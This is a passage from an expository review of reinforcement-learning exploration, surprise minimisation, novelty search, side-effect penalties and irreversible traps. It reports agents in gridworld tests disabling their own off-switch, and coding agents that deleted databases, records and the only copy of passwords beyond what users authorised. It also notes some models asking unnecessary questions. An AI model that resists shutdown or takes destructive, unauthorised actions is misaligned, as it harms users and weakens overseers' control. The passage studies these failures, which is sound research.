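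*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much time such a trap can waste. It used a curiosity method called random network distillation. One neural network keeps fixed, random connections, and a second learns to imitate its output for each observation, without predicting the future. The agent's reward is the imitation error, which shrinks as an observation becomes familiar. The agent also received a reward for reaching a goal in a maze of four rooms. In one room, an extra coordinate took a new random value at every step.

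The curious agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-directed agent, even after it had found the goal. The goal-directed agent had no curiosity reward and headed for places that were similar to the goal in its learned representation. At first that included almost everywhere, but places it visited without finding the goal became less similar, so it moved on.

The noisy maze had 371 places, if each range of the random coordinate is counted as a separate place. The curious agent visited 91 per cent of them and the goal-directed agent 36 per cent. Without the noise, the goal-directed agent had covered slightly more of the maze than the curious one. The noise wasted a lot of the curious agent's time but rarely kept it from the goal. Its success rate, originally 90 per cent, fell by about 11 per cent, while the goal-directed agent's, originally 98 per cent, fell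 by about 8 per cent.

### Four repairs and their limits

The oldest repair, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then earns a reward in a new room while it is learning about it, but none from a television whose error never falls. Progress is hard to measure, however. If the television's noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, the average squared errors in two batches of 100 observations will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. An agent that is rewarded for every fall and not penalised for rises can still collect rewards by watching. Penalising rises cancels out these chance rewards in the long run, but slow progress remains hard to detect. Rewarding progress also discourages an agent from learning any skill that takes long practice before the errors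 start to fall. The agent may then move from one new thing to the next, like a firm in Levinthal and March's failure trap, which drops each new idea before it has had enough practice to make it work.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) proposes a version that an agent cannot exploit indefinitely. Part of the agent's reward depends on the model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases. This figure never falls and cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the agent can gain only a limited amount by raising it. The paper proves that bonuses built this way from a bounded quantity that never decreases eventually leave the agent's best policy almost unchanged. The guarantee covers the policy the agent should end up with, not how quickly it gets there, and a designer still has to choose the quantity.

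Another fix is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. A network learns to predict each action the agent took from the observations before and after it. The curiosity reward uses only the features that help with this prediction, so a television that changes channels by itself should have no effect on the reward. The method fails if the agent has a remote control, as it did in Burda and colleagues' maze, because its actions then affect the screen. The method may also discard things that the agent cannot affect but needs to know about, such as an approaching storm.

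Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead subtract expected noise from the reward. Their model predicts both the next observation and the likely error in that prediction, and the reward is the actual squared error minus a multiple of the expected squared error. In small grid mazes, a television with a remote control barely affected their agent, although it greatly reduced exploration by an ordinary curious agent. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, a similar distraction trapped agents that used random network distillation and agents that ignored what they couldn't affect. Random network distillation can cope with a television that repeats a few images, because they become familiar, but this distraction had too many. The weakness of subtracting noise is that the model may fail to distinguish randomness from its own ignorance, especially in unfamiliar places, where the distinction matters most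 for exploration. If it mistakes ignorance for noise, the agent will stop exploring something it could have learned about.

Rewarding information gain deals with the problem more directly. An agent learns nothing from watching pure noise, just as it learns nothing from flipping a coin it already knows to be fair, so the reward is zero. Calculating information gain exactly is impractical for large neural networks, so researchers train several networks on the same experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. In front of a television showing noise, the networks eventually all predict the same average picture, so the reward disappears even though their predictions are still wrong.

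Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, add a correction for repetition. Their agent plans by imagining about 15 steps ahead, and a plan could otherwise earn credit for the same disagreement at every step. Conditional information gain pays only for what the earlier steps in the plan would not already have revealed. The reward for a step is

ln(K + s − c),

where K is the disagreement between the networks, s is an allowance for noise and c is the overlap with earlier steps. Suppose K is 4 and s is 1. The first step has no overlap and earns ln 5, or 1.61. If a second step would reveal exactly the same thing, the overlap is 4²/5 = 3.2 and the step earns only ln 1.8, or 0.59. If it would reveal something unrelated, it earns the full 1.61.

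Joseph and colleagues compared this method with six others on 12 tasks, five of which included a noisy TV. On the three noisy grid-maze tasks, five of the six other methods fell to almost no successes. The sixth rewarded plain disagreement between networks, so the resistance to noise comes from using several networks, not from the new correction. The correction did improve exploration. On one maze without a TV, the new method had about ten times as many successes as plain disagreement.

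The method did not do best on every task. In another maze, which had no television, a method that rewards variety in the situations visited had about twice as many successes. On an easy task with a robot arm, two simpler methods finished exploring first. The tests covered only agents that plan over short imagined sequences, and the computation needed for the correction rises steeply with the length of the plan.

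An agent rewarded for information gain can also learn things that are true but useless. Lidayan and colleagues define the value of information as the extra reward that an ideal agent could earn by having it, so knowledge that never improves a decision has no value, however much learning it took. In a second experiment, Bastankhah and colleagues gave their maze an extra dimension that agents could move through freely but never needed. The agent with random network distillation explored 65 per cent of the enlarged maze, compared with 40 per cent for the goal-directed agent. The extra space contained no randomness, so a filter for noise would not have removed the distraction.

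### The dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that living things act to keep their surprise low over the long run. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log p, so less likely events are more surprising. Critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen.

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise is relative to what an organism expects. Animals have evolved bodies and brains that in effect expect food, warmth and movement, so an animal starving in the dark is in a very surprising state. If an animal expects to be well fed 99 per cent of the time, being well fed carries about 0.01 bits of surprise and being hungry about 6.6 bits.

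Critics object that this builds the answer into the expectations, and any set of preferences can indeed be rewritten as expectations. If a state s brings reward r(s), let the agent expect that state with a probability proportional to e^r(s). Its surprise, measured with natural logarithms, is then a constant minus r(s), so the least surprising state is always the most rewarding one. An animal that loved dark rooms would be one that expected them. Friston and colleagues' reply shows that minimising surprise is compatible with leaving the room, but it doesn't predict that an animal will leave until someone specifies the animal's expectations independently. A defender can say that animals which expected dark rooms left no descendants, but then natural selection explains why animals leave the room.

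### Learning by avoiding surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that usually start each episode with no expectations about which states are likely. The agent estimates how likely each state is from what it has seen so far in the episode, and its reward is the log probability of the state it reaches. Such an agent can succeed in static surroundings by doing almost nothing, so Berseth and colleagues chose surroundings that become disorderly unless the agent intervenes.

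In Tetris, falling blocks pile up in ever-changing patterns unless the player clears them. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly, about as well as an agent penalised for losing. Curious agents made increasingly varied piles, and their play got worse. The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in a shooting game and to keep a simulated two-legged robot balanced beside a cliff or on a pedestal. Curious agents made the robot jump off, which produced a greater variety of falls.

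Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable an environment is by comparing each agent's entropy with that of an agent acting at random. In Tetris, the surprise-minimising agent's entropy was 11.9 below the random agent's on their scale, while a curious agent's was only 1.5 above it. Tetris already produces nearly as much disorder as a player could create, so a player needs skill to reduce it. In Berzerk, an Atari game, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above, which suggests that avoiding surprise there takes little skill. For this reason, they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

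Sometimes the agent needed novelty to find stability. In one game, enemies chased the agent around a house. The house had a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes, but the surprise-minimising agent didn't explore enough to find it. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early to have much less later. A similar bonus improved the robot's walking on a treadmill but added nothing on the cliff or pedestal, where the robot had already learned to balance without it.

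The researchers could also give the Tetris agent expectations in advance. When they filled its memory with images of a checkerboard, it arranged its blocks to imitate one. This fits Friston and colleagues' point that an agent's expectations determine what it will do to avoid surprise. It also fits the objection, since the checkerboard worked as an instruction from the researchers.

### An agent that chooses between the two aims

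Since each aim suits different surroundings, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that chooses between them. Before each episode, it decides whether to seek or avoid surprise, treating the two aims as slot machines and using an upper confidence bound to choose. The payout for an aim is

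|H − H₀| / H₀,

where H is the entropy of the states in the agent's episode and H₀ is the average for an agent acting at random. If H₀ is 10 and the agent reaches 12 by seeking surprise and 4 by avoiding it, the payouts are 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent will come to favour avoiding surprise. The idea is that a random agent has no control over its surroundings, so a large difference from it in either direction is a sign of control.

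Hugessen and colleagues first showed that each aim can fail on its own. In a static maze, an agent that only avoided surprise stood still, while one that only sought surprise reached the goal. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, each catch made the scene more predictable, so the surprise-avoiding agent caught them and the surprise-seeking agent left them alone. The adaptive agent, which chose between the two aims, sought surprise in the maze and avoided it in Tetris and in a large field of butterflies, where it caught more than half of them. None of these agents received a reward for the task itself.

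In a simplified version of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, the adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the score, but it did poorly in simplified versions of Space Invaders and Seaquest. In those two games, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy had little to do with playing well.

The agent can also choose the wrong aim. At very high butterfly densities, a random agent caught many butterflies just by moving around. The adaptive agent avoided them because that made it differ most from the random one, and it scored badly. At medium densities, catching and avoiding were about equally rewarding, and the agent kept switching between them. The formula measures how much control an agent has, but not whether the control is useful.

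### Raising the weight on novelty

*Unstable Dynamics of Adaptation in Unknown Environment due to Novelty Seeking* (Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky, 2013) models behaviour between the extremes. Its agent chooses repeatedly between two options. For each one, it keeps an estimate of quality, q, based on past rewards, and a level of boredom, a, which rises the more often the agent picks that option. Both fade with time. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(q − a). The weight on novelty, Φ, sets how quickly boredom builds up.

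In one example, the first option pays slightly more than the second. The agent's behaviour passes through four stages as Φ rises:

| Weight on novelty (Φ) | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | May stay with the worse option for good, depending on where it starts |
| 0.33 to 0.6 | Always comes to prefer the better option |
| 0.6 to 1.5 | Swings back and forth between the two |
| Above 1.5 | Chooses almost at random and neglects the rewards |

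The first stage resembles the greedy gambler's trap, in which a poor start leads to a lasting mistake. A moderate weight on novelty gets the agent out of this trap, so it can earn more reward than an agent that seeks only reward. At higher weights, the option the agent has been choosing loses its novelty, so the agent switches to the other until that loses its novelty too. At still higher weights, the loss of novelty cancels out any preference as soon as it begins to form.

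The useful range is narrow in this example, and it depends on the other settings. If one option is clearly better, the first stage disappears and the agent does well without a preference for novelty. The swings occur only if memories of reward fade faster than boredom does. Zgonnikov and Lubashevsky did not test the model on people, and leave open whether the settings that produce the swings are psychologically realistic.

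Lidayan and colleagues saw similar swings in a trained agent. It could pull any of 100 levers, one of which gave a reward. When they added a large bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, the agent kept alternating between the rewarding lever and others. When they based the bonus on the number of different levers it had ever tried, it explored more than it would have with no bonus and then settled on the rewarding lever.

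### Novelty search

The best evidence that pure novelty-seeking can succeed comes from evolutionary computing, in which a program repeatedly selects, copies and mutates candidate solutions. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer simulated robots through mazes. The usual method selects the robots that finish closest to the goal. Novelty search selects robots that finish far from where others have finished, regardless of the goal. A robot's novelty is the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots.

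The harder of the two mazes was deceptive because it had dead ends close to the goal, while the true route first led away from it. Novelty search solved it in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in only 3, and selecting at random in 4. Both novelty search and goal-based selection always solved the easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

Selecting for closeness failed because it kept robots in the dead ends. As with March's firms, the better alternative was too different to reach through small improvements. Novelty search also did much better than random selection, because it builds on what it finds. Once the first robots have crashed into nearby walls in all the easy ways, a robot can finish somewhere new only if it steers better, so selecting for new finishing points produces more capable robots.

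This success depended on several conditions. The maze's outer wall limited where robots could finish, and the goal was one of those places. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search nearly always failed, as did goal-based selection. They had also chosen to compare robots by where they finished, which is what matters in a maze. If the comparison had included a random number, every robot would have looked new, as every image does on a noisy TV. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) tried a task with far more possible behaviours and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for performance.

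Novelty search also resembles a trial in which only the final choice counts. The thousands of robots that fail use up only computing time, and a separate test identifies the one that reaches the goal. The selection rule does not reward success, but the researchers keep the successful robot. Lehman and Stanley's result therefore shows that a search can work without a goal, as long as something outside it can recognise and keep a solution.

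Later methods, known as quality-diversity methods, brought quality back into the search by looking for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced one of these, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating Search Spaces by Mapping Elites*. The designer divides possible behaviours into a grid, and each cell holds the best solution found so far with that kind of behaviour. The program mutates a solution from the grid, tests the result and finds the cell it belongs in. The new solution is kept if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the solution already there. A slow but unusual way of walking is therefore not replaced by a fast, ordinary one, which belongs in a different cell.

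Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used this method in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* to build a collection of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the collection and typically took less than two minutes to find one that worked. Many of these gaits would have been useless to an undamaged robot, and a search for the single fastest gait would have discarded them.

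## Agents penalised for changing their surroundings

The surprise-minimising agents of Berseth and colleagues had no task except to keep their surroundings predictable. Designers usually do have a task in mind, and want the agent to leave everything else alone. If they reward a robot only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. They cannot list everything it shouldn't break, so some researchers subtract a general penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

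r − β·d,

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight on the penalty.

### Setting the weight

With β = 0, the agent breaks the vase whenever that saves time. It gains nothing from the breakage itself, so it isn't seeking novelty. With a very large β, the penalty outweighs the reward for almost any task. Krakovna and colleagues want a value of β in between, at which an agent walks around a vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

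Suppose walking through the vase saves 1 point of reward and changes the world by 0.1, while making the omelette earns 50 points and changes it by 0.2. With any penalty weight between 10 and 250, the agent avoids the vase and makes the omelette. But if the shortcut saved 30 points, the agent would avoid the vase only at weights above 300, and at those weights it would also refuse to make the omelette. A single weight works only if the changes people want earn more reward per unit of change than the ones they don't.

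A designer might start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the range of useful weights can be so narrow that a fixed step skips it, and the agent goes from doing nothing to causing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after each harmful action and lowering it after harmless ones. This method requires some harm to occur first.

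### What to compare the world with

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its own goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. But if the penalty's baseline is the world as it was at the start, eating the sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. A large penalty with this baseline would therefore make the agent stop everybody else from changing the world, rather than make it idle.

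The second baseline, inaction, is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

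The third baseline, **stepwise inaction**, is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase. After that, the default is for the vase to stay where it is, so putting it back brings no benefit. Comparing only the immediate results could miss delayed damage, because a vase the agent has just put on a belt is still intact. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project both situations forward, assuming the agent does nothing from then on, and compare the outcomes.

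### How to measure the difference

The simplest measure of change is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This "unreachability" measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. The same problem appears in a third gridworld, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. It can't exactly restore the original state after either push, so both get the same penalty, and the agent pushes the box into the corner because that route is shorter.

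Relative reachability instead measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages this over all states. Suppose there are ten states, and pushing the box aside makes two of them unreachable, while pushing it into the corner makes six unreachable. The penalties are then 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route. Krakovna and colleagues also tested attainable utility, which measures changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals.

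| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails box | Fails box, and vase in one of two versions | Fails box |
| Relative reachability | Fails sushi | Fails vase in three of four versions | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails sushi | Fails vase, though one version sometimes passes | Passes all three |

The version of relative reachability that passed with the inaction baseline penalises only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent is not penalised for it and has no penalty to remove by putting the vase back.

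These results are limited evidence for the penalties. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on the vase test, 0.8 on the sushi test and 0 on the box test. The first two tests mainly detect faults that a badly designed penalty introduces, and only the box test shows a large benefit from a penalty. The researchers also chose the best weight for each penalty on each test using a score that counted the side effects, which a designer couldn't do without knowing which side effects to look for.

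### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) developed the third measure into a method called attainable utility preservation. They reasoned that a harmful accident usually gets in the way of many goals. Spilled paint, for example, hinders any task that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many different goals may therefore preserve its ability to do what its designers wanted, even if they gave it the wrong reward.

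The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the total future reward it could earn from that goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is the total after doing nothing for one step. Its reward is

R − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅),

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 after doing nothing but 10 and 2 after pushing a box into a corner. The total change is 4 out of 16, or 0.25. At the weight Turner and colleagues normally used, 0.67, the push costs 0.17 points, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal.

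The formula also implies that an agent with a weight λ above 1 never goes to the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing from any auxiliary goal. The fraction is then 1, and the net reward of 1 − λ is negative.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet that was already moving. The full method passed all five tests, while an agent with no penalty failed the first three. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which supports the idea that the same accidents hinder many goals.

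The off-switch test shows why the formula counts gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from interfering with the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also keep the agent from making desirable changes.

A version that looked only one step ahead also failed this test. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with later points discounted by 0.4 per cent per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. The measured change is only 1 point, although the agent would get almost no points if it never disabled the switch. The full method passed because it projected the effects of doing nothing over several steps.

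Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests in this experiment, where it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. Their results therefore don't show that measuring goals is safer than measuring reachable states. Measuring goals does take less computation, because relative reachability compares every pair of states.

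### A larger test in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and the agent earns a reward for creating or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which do not affect its reward. The agent had only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from a period of random exploration.

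The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. On a building task where new cells appeared at random, the penalised agent earned 11 per cent more reward than the other agent, with 39 per cent of the side effects. On an easy building task it also earned more reward, with 28 per cent of the side effects. On a task that involved removing cells, it matched the other agent's reward but still had about three-quarters of the side effects. On a building task with more green cells, it had 63 per cent of the side effects but earned less reward.

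A simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from the starting state, reduced side effects more on the last two tasks but also reduced reward. On the task with randomly appearing cells, where the world changed regardless of what the agent did, an agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

The agent's behaviour still depended on the penalty's weight. Turner and colleagues normally raised the weight gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The penalty also does not prevent serious mistakes while the agent is learning.

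### Which changes matter, and when inaction does harm

Measuring how much an agent changes its surroundings doesn't show whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a lot of oxygen and another produces a little poison, the penalty favours the one that produces poison. Reducing the penalty's weight doesn't remove this danger, and raising it far enough shuts down the plant. The same penalty could discourage useful side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

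Attainable utility can distinguish oxygen from poison if the auxiliary goals reflect what people care about, but then someone has to specify those goals. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) similarly proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later, and suggests learning from human feedback which tasks to include. Turner accepted part of the objection in the discussion below Vika (2020), *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Human values determine how running over pigeons differs from running over cats, and breaking vases on the other side of the planet might not affect the agent's own options. General penalties can catch some accidents that nobody listed, as the random goals did, but people still have to judge what is worth protecting.

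The other objection is that doing nothing may be dangerous. An agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it stops steering, so inaction is a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

Vika describes a related fault in the stepwise baseline, which stops an agent from undoing its useful work but also removes its reason to undo harm. In the example, an agent accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. It is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so carrying on brings no further penalty, while braking probably would. The inaction baseline would favour braking, because the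 pedestrian is unharmed if the car never sets off.

Vika proposes going back to using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that the agent would lose reward if it put a rescued vase back where it was. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and that some tasks have no clear finished state.

All these comparisons can fail in chaotic surroundings. Even a small movement may eventually change the weather, much as flipping one node can alter a large part of a chaotic Boolean network. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict such effects would either do nothing or need a penalty weight too low to prevent real harm.

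### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and run commands, often for people who haven't said what to leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and another that erased a company's main database and its backup in 2026. In one of the paper's own tests, a user asked for a folder to be tidied, and several agents deleted the only copy of some passwords along with the rubbish.

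Recent studies of such agents mostly examine whether the user authorised a change, not how large it was. When Qu and colleagues told the coding agent Claude Code exactly what it was allowed to touch, it never overstepped. When they removed that statement from the same tasks, it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in between 1.1 and 27.7 per cent of runs depending on the software around it, with the lowest rates in a program that asks before continuing.

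*SNARE* (2026) found that agents overstepped in 19.5 per cent of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. It used Thompson sampling, a method for balancing exploration and exploitation, to concentrate on the situations where agents overstepped most, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous, for example when the user asked to forward an email and two emails fitted the description. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised changes but asked more unnecessary questions than any other model.

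The researchers then told three models to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorised changes fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but the completion rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. That understates the effect on completion, because 45 of the 115 tasks were ambiguous and counted as complete whatever the model did. On the other 70, GPT-5.4's completion rate fell from about 93 to 66 per cent. However, nobody answered the models' questions, so with a real user some of these failures would only have been delays.

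Judging changes by whether the user authorised them still leaves open the question of which changes matter. Three people judged 106 of the changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and they reached no clear majority on whether the user had authorised 28 of them. For the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases.

Designers still use penalties and rewards to train agents. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts a weight times the estimated irreversibility of an action, which is close to the 2018 formula. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes a more specific method, in which a simulated user edited files while the model was working and the model earned a reward if it didn't undo those edits. This method needs no general measure of change, but it protects only what the designers thought to include.

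Training agents only with penalties has the same result as in the gridworlds. *RLVP* (2026) penalised agents for forbidden steps and found that, without a reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. Agents learned to do the task with almost no violations when the researchers also rewarded success, gave credit for required steps, provided examples of good behaviour, and phased out some of this guidance.

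## Agents in a world where some mistakes cannot be undone

The gambler could always leave a bad slot machine, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot try again. Researchers use the word "trap" for a situation that an agent can enter but never leave. Traps make exploration much riskier, because an agent can lose all its future rewards in one experiment.

### What ergodicity hides

Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic. This means that an agent with a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*). Some textbooks define ergodicity more strictly, requiring that each fixed policy eventually lead to a single set of states, wherever the agent starts.

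Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, show what can go wrong without ergodicity. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80.

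Those averages apply to a robot that is still working at the start of each trip. On the direct route, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trips and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500. When lost deliveries are counted, the direct route earns no more than 8,910 points on average, however long the robot was meant to work. The safe route has the higher average total from the 23rd trip onward.

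*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, an agent that picks at random loses half of the possible reward on average. A better learning method can't help, because the first choice determines all later rewards.

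### Agents that must try everything

No agent can guarantee low regret in a world with unknown traps, so theorists have studied a weaker goal called asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this goal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. In the strong version, the gap between its expected future reward and the best it could expect from its current position shrinks to zero. In the weak version, only the average of that gap over time must shrink to zero, so the agent can still make occasional mistakes. The agent must meet the goal in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

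An agent can meet this goal despite past errors. Even an agent in a trap meets it, because all policies do equally well there. But pursuing the goal is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that if an agent is sure to become strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then in the real one it will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to reach its own destruction. The theorem requires one assumption about the real world, which the proof makes clear.

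Suppose an agent crosses a busy motorway 50 times and never again. A second world could be identical to the real one, except that the 51st crossing unlocks the highest possible reward for ever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it therefore misses the reward and never becomes optimal. But that world is also computable, so the agent's guarantee of becoming optimal has to hold there. The agent must therefore cross a 51st time, then a 52nd, and so on without end.

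This is the "try everything" lemma. It applies to any plan a program could carry out, starting from any situation that keeps recurring and that a program could recognise. The imaginary world is like the decoys that can keep a greedy gambler on the wrong machine, because the agent can rule it out only by trying the option it has been avoiding.

An agent that keeps crossing is almost certain to be killed eventually. If each crossing has at least a probability ε of killing it, its chance of surviving n crossings is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 500 crossings is 0.7 per cent. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might always be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump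 to settle the question.

The proof works only if the imaginary world is clearly better than the real one. An agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward at almost every step loses little by ignoring the possibility of a better world. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the real world has "no heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward doesn't approach the maximum. Designers could try to avoid the theorem by promising near-maximal rewards for ever, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would amount to freezing the agent's policy. The three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal try everything even if there is a heaven. One of them uses Thompson sampling, and the other two explore when they expect to gain enough information.

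If the agent is not destroyed, it never again meets a recurring, recognisable situation in which it could cause its own destruction with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself would have lost many of its normal abilities. That interpretation doesn't always fit, because the theorem would also count an agent as incapacitated if somebody had fenced off every motorway and cliff.

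The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable world, so it doesn't show that all exploration is fatal. An agent has no reason to keep crossing a motorway if its designers have ruled out a great reward for doing so, or if it aims only to match a human's performance. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the agent could be destroyed long after it had done all the work anyone wanted from it.

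### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues also give an example of an agent that explores too little. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the ways the world might be, and updates it as evidence arrives. It chooses repeatedly between two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, or else it gives 0 for ever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to 0 for ever and 1/4 to 1 from the first step, step 0, and it spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting points. Each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the previous step's, and rewards are scaled so that earning 0.5 for ever is worth 0.5.

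Trying the unfamiliar action at step 0 has a 1/4 chance of revealing a reward of 1 for ever. Otherwise the agent loses one step's pay, and returning to the familiar action is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The test is therefore worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never testing, so the agent explores.

Now suppose it tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting point up to then. The later starting points had a combined prior probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the agent now gives "never" a probability of 102/103. Another test is worth at most

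102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The familiar action provides no evidence about the other one, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it never tests again. If the unfamiliar action would have started paying at step 101, the agent loses half of the possible reward for ever.

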